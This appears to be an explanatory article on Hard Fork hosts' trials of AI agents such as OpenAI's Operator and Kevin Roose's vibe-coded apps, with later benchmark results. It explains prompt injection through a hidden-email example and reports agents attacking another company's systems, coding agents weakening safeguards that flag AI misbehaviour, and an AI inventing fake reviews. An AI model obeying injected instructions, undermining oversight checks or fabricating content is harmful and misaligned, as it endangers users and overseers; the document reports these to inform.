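# Hard Fork on AI agents and Kevin Roose's vibe-coding experiments

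## The podcast, its hosts and the kinds of AI agent they tested

*Hard Fork* is a technology podcast that The New York Times has published since October 2022. For almost four years its hosts were Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, and Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. They mostly discussed the week's news, but they also tried AI products and told listeners how it went. From late 2024 on, some of those products were AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by using software instead of only answering in text. Roose and Newton tried agents that operate websites, agents that write programs, and eventually agents that work inside a user's accounts.

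These were journalists' trials, not laboratory tests. A host picked an everyday chore, gave it to the agent and described the result, usually after one attempt or a few. Listeners can learn little from this about how often an agent succeeds, but somewhat more about where non-engineers get stuck.

### *Hard Fork* and its successor

The show began as a pitch about cryptocurrency. Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times* that he and Newton first proposed a three-host program called "Not Gonna Make It", about Web 3.0, meme stocks and the metaverse, and the Times turned it down. Then the technology journalist Kara Swisher left her Times podcast, which freed up a podcast feed, and the Times gave it to the two of them. Hard Fork, the name they settled on, is also crypto slang for a change to a blockchain's rules that splits it in two. ChatGPT came out weeks after the first episode. Roose had already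 written a book on AI and had sources in the industry, the audience kept growing, and the hosts decided to cover AI almost exclusively.

New episodes came out on Fridays. Roose had been a Times columnist since 2017 (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). Newton had never worked for the paper. He was the longtime Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site, before founding Platformer in October 2020, which he kept running while co-hosting the podcast. He also had a background in improv comedy, which partly explains the tone of the product tests.

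In June 2026 Roose announced that he would leave the Times and start a company with Newton. He expected their final episode to come in August, but it seems to have come a few weeks later. The August 28 episode included "the final HatGPT", the last installment of a recurring segment. The last episode with both hosts was probably the one of September 18, which the Times' *Hard Fork* feed lists as an "Exit AMA" (a session of answering listeners' questions) to close "this chapter" of the show. The following week the feed carried an interview from another Times podcast, and on October 1 the Times introduced Max Read, a technology writer, as guest host for the next few months. The Times was still releasing new episodes in November.

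On September 16, NPR (2026) announced Roose and Newton's new show, *Machine Gods*, as a twice-weekly, video-first program with a radio version to follow in early 2027. The show was out by October 22, and the hosts discussed misbehaving AI agents in the first episode, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The same article lists Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as financial backers, and quotes the hosts' promise that funders will not influence editorial decisions. The agent tests described below all date from the Times years, when the hosts had other conflicts of interest to disclose.

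### What the hosts disclosed

The hosts had two disclosures to make, which regular listeners probably knew well. The first was that the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train AI models, and had sued Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, in December 2025. The second was that Newton's partner worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

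This matters because the hosts were reviewing those firms' products. OpenAI made Operator, a browser agent they tried. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose coding assistant Copilot came up on air as the older way of programming with AI. Anthropic made both Claude computer use and Claude Code. A Times columnist who pans an OpenAI product is therefore criticizing his employer's opponent in court, and praise for Claude is praise for the company that employs one host's partner. Newton had also written about the lawsuit in Platformer in early January 2024, presenting it as one of several challenges to come over language models' "free-riding".

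A comparison in which Claude beats an OpenAI product deserves the most suspicion, because both conflicts favor that result. A failure by Claude or a success by Operator goes against the hosts' interests, so it counts for a little more. None of this shows that either host slanted a verdict.

The show and Roose also had less formal ties to the AI companies. By Roose's count, the show had interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice, Anthropic's Dario Amodei twice, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis three times, and a program that wants such guests back has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Roose also habitually used the kinds of products he was reviewing, and in his farewell essay he jokes about having enlisted Claude as his career adviser. Specific details are a listener's best protection against any resulting bias, because it is much easier to judge independently whether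 an app opened and did its job than whether an agent felt "impressive".

### How an agent works

A chatbot takes in a message and returns a message. Ask it to book a table for four on Friday and it will suggest restaurants, perhaps explain how to reserve, and leave the booking to the user. An agent uses the same sort of language model, but a surrounding program gives the model tools, such as a mouse pointer or a command line, and keeps calling on it until the job is done. The cycle runs roughly like this:

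1. The user states a goal: a table for four, Friday, around seven.
2. The program shows the model the current state of things, for instance a picture of the restaurant's booking page.
3. The model picks one next action and writes it in a form the program can execute, such as a click on the date menu.
4. The program performs the action and returns the result. The menu is open, or there is an error message, or seven o'clock is gone.
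5. The model compares that result with the goal and chooses again, until it judges the task finished, gives up or asks the user.

Step 5 has the most effect on whether a task succeeds. Suppose each action has a 95 percent chance of going right, independently of the others, and the agent never notices its mistakes. It would then complete a 20-action task correctly only about 36 percent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 99 percent per action, it would succeed about 82 percent of the time. An agent can do far better than this if it checks its results and backs up when something looks wrong. If it misreads the screen and carries on, it can make a booking for the wrong date.

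An agent rarely completes a task without any involvement from the user. Passwords, payments and choices left open by the original request, such as whether 9:30 is close enough to "around seven", are natural points for it to hand control back. On *How Based is Grok 3?*, the Hard Fork episode of February 21, 2025, Roose said that in his own coding projects he had to step in when a program needed a database or had to log in to a service. The tools also prompted him to make technical decisions in terms he did not understand. He said he could tell the AI to decide for him, but then he might not like the result.

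Agents differ mainly in what they can access and control. A browser agent operates websites made for people by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A coding agent writes computer code, runs it, reads the errors and corrects them. It can notice its mistakes more easily than a browser agent can, because a crashed program produces an error message, while a web page with the wrong item in the cart looks much like a page with the right one. A personal agent has ongoing access to a user's accounts, such as email, calendar and files, and may act without being asked each time. Its mistakes are the hardest to undo, because most emails can't be recalled once sent.

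The categories of agent overlap. A coding agent with the password to someone's inbox is in practice a personal agent, whatever its maker calls it. By the beginning of October 2026, personal agents had become a mass-market product. OpenAI and Meta had both released one, and the Times's reporters were discussing them on *Hard Fork* with its new guest host.

### Two ways to reach a website

An AI agent can use an online service in two ways. One is through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs exchange data directly. The agent sends a request in a fixed format, such as for all reservations on a given date, and gets back a structured list. The other is through the page that people see, where the agent has to find the right button, wait for things to load, close the cookie pop-up and work out which of several numbers is the price.

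Using an API is faster than clicking through a website and much less likely to break when a designer moves a button. But the service has to offer an API, and may charge for it or limit what it returns. Clicking works, at least in principle, on any site a person can use, which is the argument for browser agents. But it is slow and error-prone, and many site owners try to block automated visitors.

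Roose ran into this choice when he wanted his bookmarked posts from X in a spreadsheet. The AI tool (he thought it was Claude) told him that X's API cost money and offered to write a program that would collect the bookmarks through a browser instead. He took the free option. Newton joked that Roose had joined the bots that X's owner, Elon Musk, was trying to get rid of. The problem behind the joke is real, because the free way to get the spreadsheet involved doing something Musk objected to.

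### What "vibe coding" means

The bookmark tool was an example of vibe coding, a term Roose explained to Newton on the same episode. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, had coined it only weeks earlier, in a post on X at the beginning of February 2025. He was describing small hobby projects in which he told an AI tool what he wanted, let it write the code, and stepped in when something stopped working. He wrote that he would "say stuff, run stuff, and copy paste stuff" and that it mostly worked.

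Vibe coding means building software by describing it in plain language and accepting the AI's code while reading little or none of it. A professional who has a model write a function and then reads every line is programming with AI, but is not vibe coding. Karpathy could have read the code but chose not to, while Roose, by his own account, did not know enough programming to follow what the AI was doing and could only look at the end result.

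In its early years, GitHub Copilot completed code as a programmer typed, a bit like the suggestions on a phone keyboard. Roose told Newton that people still had to know how to program to get much out of it. The newer tools he named, including Cursor, Replit, Bolt and Lovable, let the user start by describing the app. Newton had some doubts about English as a programming language. A friend who ran a tech company had told him that all a chief executive ever did was give engineers instructions in English, and that it worked a little over half the time.

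Vibe coding does not require an agent. Roose did some of his early projects in the ordinary chat windows of Claude and ChatGPT, which at the time mostly could not run the programs they wrote, so he had to copy the code and paste it somewhere else. Someone working this way does the fourth step of the cycle above by hand, running the program and giving any error message to the model. A coding agent does this step itself, leaving the user little to do except ask and approve. This is pleasant, but it also removes most of the user's chances to notice a problem. Roose himself said that the AI might be inserting malicious code and that, as a non-programmer, he had no way of knowing.

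### Prompt injection and sandboxes

Besides writing bad code, an agent can do harm by obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or message. This is called a prompt injection attack. Suppose a user asks a personal agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger's address. The user can't see the order, but the agent can read it and may obey.

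The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of the email as one stream of words. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions that appear in the wrong place, which helps, but it doesn't separate the request from the email as strictly as ordinary software can separate commands from data. A chatbot without tools that falls for the trick mostly just produces a bad answer, while an agent with access to an inbox can send the bank statement.

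A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do by restricting which files, accounts and tools it can reach. It does not make the agent less likely to make mistakes. For example, a developer might give a coding agent a copy of one project folder and no internet connection. If the agent then runs a command that deletes everything it can find, the developer loses only that copy.

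The restrictions also take away the reasons for having an agent. For example, an agent without access to a calendar can't reschedule a dentist's appointment. With consumer products, the user usually has to decide how much access to give the agent, and may be the person least able to judge.

The tests took place in this order:

- **Late 2024 to early 2025:** Claude computer use and OpenAI Operator, agents that use a web browser.
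- **February 2025:** Roose's vibe-coding experiments, which he presented on the February 21 episode.
- **January 2026:** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subject of the January 9 episode.
- **Early 2026:** Moltbot, a personal agent, and the risks of giving such a system access to one's accounts.

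## Claude computer use and OpenAI Operator: agents that use a web browser

Anthropic released a preview of Claude computer use in October 2024. It let the company's language model control a whole computer, not only a web browser, using screenshots. Loukides (2024), in *Radar Trends to Watch*, a monthly roundup for programmers, considered it the most striking release of the month, but thought sending screenshots back and forth was "clumsy at best" and listed security among its many problems.

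The preview was meant for developers. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that they had to run a Docker container (an isolated software environment) on their own hardware to use it. In Hard Fork's January 31 episode, *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025), Roose and Newton described the preview and Google's Project Mariner, which Roose had seen in a demonstration, as very early versions of the idea. Neither host described trying Claude computer use himself, but they did test OpenAI's Operator, which anyone in the United States could pay to use.

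### How Operator worked

OpenAI launched Operator on January 23, 2025, for subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan. Both hosts paid for the plan, though Newton first asked himself whether he was really going to spend that much.

Roose said many people had expected an AI that would take over their computer. Operator instead opened a second browser, which ran on OpenAI's servers and appeared inside the user's own browser window. The user could watch the pointer move, or leave and do something else. The second browser had none of the user's bookmarks or saved logins, which mattered a great deal.

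Like Claude, the model behind Operator worked from screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator was supposed to hand the browser over to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and OpenAI promised not to take screenshots while the user was in control. Operator was also supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. Roose used the handover to log in to the delivery service DoorDash, and Newton was relieved to hear that he hadn't typed his password into the chat.

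Newton granted that an API would have been more efficient, but said OpenAI wanted an agent that could work without one. He saw the long-term goal as a virtual coworker. Roose thought this explained the price, since $200 a month is a lot for a chatbot but very little for a remote employee.

### Newton's walking tours and groceries

Newton reported one good result and one bad one. OpenAI had suggested both tasks, so any bias in their selection should have favored Operator.

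The successful task was a search for walking tours in London. Operator opened TripAdvisor, ran the search, read the listings and suggested tours within a couple of minutes. Newton, who had no trip planned, was impressed by the technical feat but thought he could have done it faster himself. The task was also forgiving, since it required no purchase or login and almost any list of tours would have been acceptable.

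For the other test, Newton asked Operator to help him buy groceries on Instacart, a delivery service. He expected this to go smoothly, because Instacart was an OpenAI partner and its chief executive sat on OpenAI's board. Operator opened the site and began searching for milk, which he hadn't asked for, in Des Moines, Iowa, though he lives in San Francisco. His best guess was that Instacart looks for shops near the computer visiting the site, which in this case was a server in Iowa.

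He then tried to pick a San Francisco grocery store, and Operator entered the store's address as the delivery address. In the end he had to take over the browser, log in to his account and choose the store himself. By that point the job had already taken at least ten times as long as doing it by hand. (Instacart's chief product officer, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, had said that Operator made ordering groceries "incredibly easy".)

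Only the delivery address error looks like a simple misreading of a form. Operator used Des Moines as the location because it didn't have Newton's and didn't prompt him for it. Newton noted that Instacart's site prompts new customers for their location first.

### Roose's domain name, lunch and surveys

Roose gave Operator a harder job and got a better result. He and Newton needed a website for a secret project, so he asked the agent to research available domain names, buy the best one under $50, then buy a hosting account and configure the settings. He estimated the work would have taken him half an hour. When he came back from getting a snack and coffee, most of it was finished.

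Roose still had to enter his credit card number, supply an address for the registration and choose a hosting plan. His impression was that Operator did "90% of the work". At first the agent kept stopping to ask things like whether he wanted a .com or a .net, and Roose compared it to a new and very insecure intern. He told it to make the most reasonable decision itself and ask only when it could not continue.

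That instruction worked well for a choice between .com and .net, where either answer would do. On Instacart, Operator had made a decision without asking and ended up in the wrong state. Users who want fewer interruptions have to accept more guesses, and they can't easily tell in advance which will be bad.

Roose also used Operator to send lunch to Mike Isaac, a Times colleague on deadline. He asked for enough food for two people, and the agent picked a taco place and ordered two tacos, which are small at that restaurant. It didn't question the order until Roose asked whether that sounded like enough, and then it agreed that it should probably order more.

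Next he tried to make money. Operator refused to play online poker for him, saying it couldn't help with gambling. It did fill out online surveys, earning $1.20 in about 45 minutes. At that rate, $1.60 an hour, it would need 125 hours, or just over five days nonstop, to cover one month's subscription. This estimate assumes an endless supply of surveys and excludes the cost of computing, which Roose joked had run to hundreds of dollars.

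Operator could not use some sites at all. Roose wanted to add links to his Times articles to his personal website, but the agent could not open the Times's site, which didn't surprise him given the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. It couldn't open Reddit or YouTube either. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, would not let him buy one through Operator, so he had to use a competitor.

Another reporter, whose test ran in the NZ Herald, had similarly mixed results. Operator found in the fine print of an internet deal that the price would go up by $16 after an introductory period, but it overspent on eggs.

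Roose said on air that parts of Operator were "pretty janky" and that most people would not get much value from it. In his Times column, he concluded that it was usually more trouble than it was worth. Newton called it "pretty bad at a lot of tasks" but enjoyed watching a computer use itself. Within days he had found an agent he liked better, OpenAI's deep research, which researches a question on the web and writes a report. In Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, he wrote that it still made mistakes but was a remarkable step forward in speed and average quality. Its job is easier than Operator's in one respect, because it only has to read websites, not buy anything from them.

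### OSWorld scores then and now

The hosts disagreed more about the future of browser agents than about their current abilities. Newton based his optimism on OSWorld, a benchmark on which Claude computer use scored 14.9% in October 2024 and the model behind Operator scored 38.1% three months later. He noted that 38.1% would still be a failing grade on almost any test, but said that if progress continued at the same rate for another three to six months, computers would be very good at using themselves.

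OSWorld has 369 tasks involving websites, desktop programs and files. After the agent finishes a task, a program checks the state of the computer. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, lists the human score from the original OSWorld paper as 72.36% and the best early model's score as 12.24%. Newton's two figures are 23.2 percentage points apart. Another rise of that size would have brought the score to 61.3% in April 2025, and a further one would have brought it to 84.5% in July, well above the human score.

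That was too fast. At the end of July 2025, XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark, wrote that there was still "significant room for improvement toward human-level performance". Scores did later reach that level. By August 7, 2026, the best result was 90.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

The old and new scores are not strictly comparable, because XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems with the benchmark in July 2025 and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. Some tasks had broken when websites changed, and others were ambiguous. But the repairs can hardly explain most of a rise from 38% to 86%, so Newton was right about the direction, even though he was wrong about the timing.

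The top scores left little room to tell good agents apart, and a harder version appeared in June 2026. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 46.7% in early September. This score gives partial credit for each stage of a task the agent gets right, so the share of tasks it completed in full would be no higher and probably much lower. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

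Two benchmarks from November 2026 come closer to the chores that Roose and Newton tried. One is OpenAI's own LifeVal, which has 169 everyday tasks, including grocery shopping. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%, and the older GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%. But the Korean-language summary *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish the full list of tasks or the scoring method, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

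The other is ShellBench, which a group outside OpenAI built from 100 tasks such as booking venues and reconciling expenses. The agent has to work from a messy collection of emails, receipts and outdated records. Faisal (2026) reported in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra came first there too, but completed only 62.5% of the tasks. At that failure rate, someone still needs to check the agent's work.

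### Whether websites would let agents in

Roose's main objection was about the websites, and better scores would not have answered it. He didn't think the internet would "sit still and allow this to happen". A news site sets its advertising prices on the assumption that people see the ads. If 10, 20 or 30 percent of its visitors were agents, advertisers would be paying to show some of their ads to software. He expected publishers and online shops to fight back.

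Newton wondered whether ads might persuade agents. For example, Operator might go to order dinner, see an ad for McDonald's and ask Roose whether he would like that instead. Roose took this seriously. He thought shops would start putting messages on their pages to influence what agents bought, and restaurants might give themselves names like "Operator pick me". This would be similar to prompt injection, but milder and commercial. A restaurant's name is public and not obviously an attack, so it would be harder to filter out than a hidden command.

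Roose's tests supported the first half of his argument, since four well-known sites already blocked Operator. The $1.20 he made from surveys also illustrates his argument, though he didn't present it that way, because whoever paid it presumably wanted a person's opinions.

Other companies worked with OpenAI on the launch, including DoorDash, Instacart, Uber and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. They make money from orders, so it matters less to them whether a person or an agent places them. OpenAI told such businesses that agents could bring them more visitors who buy something. So one would expect businesses like these to welcome agents, and sites that depend on people's attention to resist them.

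Roose was right to expect resistance from shops as well as publishers. GoDaddy blocked Operator even though it depends on sales. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that could shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon argued that such an agent needs the store's permission as well as the customer's. Large shops have reasons to want people on their pages, including selling ads and recommending other products. AI companies released more agents despite the resistance, and OpenAI's next ones had more ways to access a user's accounts.

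### "A" browser and "your" browser

Newton's trouble with Instacart led him to distinguish between an agent that uses *a* browser and one that uses *your* browser. Operator used a browser that initially had no information about him. His own browser was already logged in everywhere and had his payment details, so an agent working there would be much faster and need less help, but it would also create far greater privacy and security risks. Newton did not know how anyone would solve this, but he was sure the future was not a virtual browser where he had to type in all his logins.

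On July 17, 2025, OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate Operator site would close. The new agent combined the work of the Operator and deep research teams. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, members of the two teams said it also had a terminal, a text window for running commands, through which it could call APIs and, if the user signed in, reach services such as Google Drive. It went back to using APIs alongside the browser, although Roose had said on the podcast that Operator essentially removed the need for them.

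Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI launched personal agents called dots on September 29, 2026, at its annual developer event. Dots went further than earlier agents because they keep working between conversations and can act before the user asks. For example, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

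At first Dots required a plan costing at least $100 a month, partly because they used so much computing power, Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Roose's joke about the cost of his surveys therefore had some truth to it. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20, a tenth of the price of Operator. The company credited more efficient models, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

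A dot still uses a browser on OpenAI's computers, so in Newton's terms it is *a* browser. But since December 2 the dot has been able to log in to websites with the user's saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the address and approves, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If the password comes from the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says the AI model never sees it.

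Newton was therefore right that people would not put up with typing in their details every time, but he didn't foresee that the virtual browser would survive and the logins would move into it. Hiding the password helps keep the model from leaking it. It doesn't help much if the dot is already signed in to a shop and comes across a page with hidden instructions, because it no longer needs the password. OpenAI says its protections reduce that risk without removing it.

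### Roose's warning about hacking

Roose was more worried about safety than privacy. AI safety experts had told him they were concerned about letting models make decisions and carry them out. Roose had just told Operator to make money, and it had filled out surveys. He imagined a malicious user giving the same instruction to an agent a few versions later, and the agent deciding that the best way was to break into people's cryptocurrency wallets.

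In his example the user is malicious, but the same thing could happen with a careless user, since an order to make money doesn't rule out any methods. The usual defense is to train the model to refuse certain kinds of task, as Operator did when asked to play poker. This works best when the user requests the forbidden activity, and is harder when the request is innocent and the agent comes up with the forbidden step itself partway through. OpenAI's other safeguards included a second model that watched Operator for suspicious behavior and could pause it.

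Roose's example of an agent stealing cryptocurrency to fill its user's wallet is still hypothetical. But in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, covered below with Claude Code and Moltbot, agents attacked another company's systems without a malicious user telling them to. Less dramatic failures are common. In the ShellBench tests, where some tasks contained planted malicious instructions, 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check.

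## Kevin Roose's vibe-coding experiments of early 2025

Operator repeatedly had trouble on other companies' websites, but Roose had more success asking AI tools to build small websites and apps for him. He described the results in "Vibecoding 101", a segment of the February 21 episode of Hard Fork, and then in a column that The New York Times published on February 27 and The Irish Times reprinted as *Not a Coder?*. By then he had been building things this way for several months, so he began before Karpathy named it vibe coding.

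According to Free Malaysia Today's *Does ‘vibe coding’ make everyone a programmer?* (2025), vibe coding was known only within the AI community until Roose's column introduced it to people who did not follow AI closely.

### The apps, and how much of a novice Roose was

The column opens with "I am not a coder", and Roose says he can't write a line of Python, JavaScript or C++. On the podcast he called himself "a former programmer". As a teenager he built websites and small JavaScript projects, and spent an excruciating summer trying to learn the animation software Flash. He gave up coding in college. The column also mentions the websites and Flash, but its first line on its own suggests he had no experience.

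The difference matters because Roose said that a little programming experience still helped. A reporter for The Information, a technology news site, tried AI coding tools as a novice and found them "practically useless" for beginners. Bojan Tunguz, a former Nvidia engineer who vibe-coded for fun, told the site he would not recommend it to anyone who had never coded. Roose's results therefore show what a rusty hobbyist could do in early 2025, and a complete beginner might have done worse.

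He talked or wrote about these projects:

| Project | Purpose | Tool and time, where Roose gave them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast summarizer | Transcribe long episodes, summarize them and store the summaries in a searchable database | | Built |
| Bookmark exporter | Copy his saved posts from X into a spreadsheet | Claude, he thought | Built; he got his bookmarks |
| Personal website | Make it look "more cyberpunk" | | Redesigned, but not yet online in February |
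| Will It Fit in My Trunk? | Check whether objects would fit in his car when he moved house | Built the day before he described it | "It hasn't steered me wrong yet" |
| Hot Tub Time Machine | Remind Newton to maintain his hot tub | Replit, about half an hour | Newton gave up on it after a few days |
| LunchBox Buddy | Suggest a school lunch from a photo of the fridge | Bolt, about 10 minutes | Suggested a turkey sandwich |
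| Inbox autopilot | Answer his email in his own style | Weeks of trying | Unfinished when he wrote the column |

### From a photo of a fridge to a turkey sandwich

Roose described LunchBox Buddy in the most detail. He asked Bolt for an app that would use a photo of what was in the fridge to help him pack his son's lunch. Bolt split the job into parts, making a basic web page, choosing an image-recognition tool to identify the foods, and writing an algorithm to turn the list of foods into meals.

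When a decision came up, such as whether the app should list nutritional facts, Bolt offered Roose several options. When the code failed, Bolt tried to repair it, or went back to the step before the problem and took a different approach. The app was ready after about 10 minutes, with a name Bolt had picked, and it suggested a generic turkey sandwich.

This is impressive for one request and a few multiple-choice answers, but the sandwich is weak evidence that the app worked. It would be a sensible school lunch for many American families, and Roose did not say whether he had turkey in his fridge. An app that didn't use the photo could have made the same suggestion. A better test would be to upload a photo of a fridge containing only eggs and leftover rice and see whether the suggestion changed.

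### Newton's hot tub

Roose made Hot Tub Time Machine for Newton, who later reported back. Newton had bought a hot tub and found that he had to monitor its pH, alkalinity and calcium, add chemicals at different intervals and drain it twice a year. He wanted software that would check in with him and stop the tub from turning into "a bacterial soup".

Roose asked Replit for an app that would list the maintenance that kind of hot tub needs. He got a pink website with weekly, monthly, quarterly and annual chores. It also emailed reminders, each with a poem about hot tubs. Newton pressed a test button during the recording, and the email arrived.

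The software ran, and Newton said the page looked beautiful. But when he opened the task list, he found "an overwhelming number of things to do", which was the problem he had started with. In January 2026 he wrote in Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer* that the app was more a proof of concept than a serious tool, and that he had abandoned it "in frustration after a few days". He didn't explain the frustration, but the first-draft design seems a likelier cause than a crash, because Roose had called the app a prototype and offered to flesh it out.

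The hosts also didn't check the app's advice on air. Its instructions to Newton were to add a cup of non-chlorine shock (a water treatment) every week, and nobody compared them with the manual.

### "Software for one"

Roose called these projects "software for one", meaning small apps that solve a problem in one person's life and have no real market. No company would pay programmers to build an app that works out what fits in Roose's car trunk, but one person's convenience is enough to justify the app if making it takes 10 minutes and a free account.

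Roose admitted that some of his apps "only sort of work". That is tolerable when the maker is the only user, knows what the app is supposed to do and can manage without it. But the maker is also the only tester, so nobody else will find the faults.

Some projects readers sent him did not fit the label. One searched Zillow, a property site, for signs of rent-gouging in Los Angeles after the Palisades fire. An error in that tool may implicate a landlord who did nothing wrong, which is more serious than a trunk app misjudging whether a lamp will fit in the car.

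A blog post, *What Kevin Roose Missed About Vibecoding*, complained that Roose had undersold vibe coding by treating it as a hobby. It predicted less software for one and more "software for the overlooked", built by people outside the tech industry for communities the industry ignores. It also argued that people were already starting real businesses this way, though the only one it mentioned was its author's own startup. Paying customers would expect far more than Roose's apps could offer, and Roose recommended vibe coding for hobby projects, not essential tasks.

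### What went wrong

Some failures stopped the work. Roose had to handle logins and databases himself, and if a service had no API, the AI could not create one. Google Photos and Apple's Voice Memos gave him trouble because neither was designed to work well with outside add-ons. Much of what a personal tool needs is inside another company's product, and Operator had met a similar obstacle on the web.

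Two other projects failed even though the pages looked finished. When Roose tried to make a website for a tire shop in his neighborhood, the AI invented reviews, attributed them to the shop's Yelp page and put them under testimonials. He also tried to turn a long article of his into an interactive website, but the AI left out about half the text.

These mistakes are worse than login errors, which are at least obvious. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error messages will catch neither, because a page with fake reviews loads without errors. Roose was likely to notice that half of an article was missing because he had written it himself, but he would have been less likely to notice a gap in a subject he didn't know.

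Roose had no chance of spotting problems in the code. When he said that the AI might be inserting something malicious, Newton asked whether he had checked his computer for a Bitcoin miner, a program that uses someone's machine to earn cryptocurrency, and he hadn't. Nothing suggests that any of his tools did this, and an accidental security hole seems more likely. Anil Dash, who has helped build several companies that make programming easier, warned in *Vibe Coding* (2025) that people who don't understand the generated code won't know when it lets a stranger take over their system.

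### Should people still learn to code?

In the column, Roose also worried about crime and jobs. He thought an AI able to write useful software might also write malicious software, or even carry out cyberattacks by itself. He wrote that he might be panicking if he were a junior programmer, and he feared that programming was only the first white-collar profession AI would disrupt.

Newton later interviewed Kuyda, the founder of Wabi, for a Platformer article headlined *This founder isn't hiring junior engineers anymore*. Her decision fits Roose's fear, but she is one employer, and her company depends on vibe-coded apps succeeding.

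On the podcast, Newton brought up a blog post about junior developers who supervise an AI without learning why the code works. Roose agreed this was a real problem and compared it to people losing their sense of direction once they had Google Maps. He still thought learning to code made sense for some people. He expected software engineers to become more like product managers, who decide what to build, oversee the design and step in when something breaks.

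Newton was happy for most engineers to stop reading code, as long as "a solid core of people" could still understand AI systems in full technical detail. Otherwise, he said, the only way to find out how an AI works would be to ask it and trust the answer.

This is a better reason to keep teaching programming than the job market, since demand for programmers may or may not grow. It also looks less abstract than it did in 2025, because somebody has to be able to recognize changes like those OpenAI reported in October 2026. Two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

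### Gary Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, replied to the column within days. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose* (2025), published on March 2, he wrote that the column came off as marketing for AI companies. He argued that Roose's apps copied existing examples, that Roose underestimated the last 20% of the work, and that novices could not debug what the AI wrote. He also faulted the Times for not making Roose run his ideas past experts, and he feared that articles like this would discourage children from learning to code.

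That fear doesn't fit the podcast very well, since both hosts had just said that some people should keep learning. Marcus also overlooked Roose's teenage websites when he wrote that Roose had, by his own admission, never written a line of code.

Marcus inferred the lack of experts from the text of Roose's column, and the text supports him. Roose quoted Karpathy on vibe coding in general and cited Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on how much of the company's new code came from AI, but he quoted no independent engineer on his own apps. A first-person column doesn't need a panel of experts, but one programmer's opinion of LunchBox Buddy's code would have been useful.

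The Times did much more reporting later. For a March 2026 magazine article, Clive Thompson spoke to more than 70 software developers. Willison (2026), one of those developers, thought the article described the industry accurately. The article addresses the complaint about the newspaper, but it doesn't correct the problems with the previous year's column.

Marcus found a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that already suggested recipes from a photo of a fridge, and a finished app that did the same. He presumed that the AI had trained on code like this, which is plausible, but he didn't compare the project's code with Roose's.

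Roose never said the idea was original, and originality doesn't matter to a parent who wants a lunch suggestion. But he called vibe coding the best way he had found to show skeptics what AI could do, and an exercise many others have done is a poor choice for that. The rival app also undercuts his claim that such tools have no market.

As a general claim about AI, the objection has become less convincing. Dash was still arguing in December 2025 that a vibe-coding tool "absolutely won't make something truly new". In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions of the proofs, though it withdrew three of the manuscripts after finding a sign error. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's researchers also said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key insights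 for training GPT-6.2 Astra. These results don't make a lunch app original, and someone who asks for a familiar kind of app will probably still get one.

Marcus compared AI-written code to driverless cars, which mostly worked for decades before anyone could rely on them. He expected its errors to last for decades too. Roose's best evidence for this view was his own inbox autopilot. He had a lunch app in 10 minutes, but after weeks he still didn't have a program he could trust to answer his email.

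Professionals have since used AI to finish very large projects. Bun is a widely used set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

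The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and resolved 128 bugs from the old version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had an incentive to present the port favorably. But Bun is in public use, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

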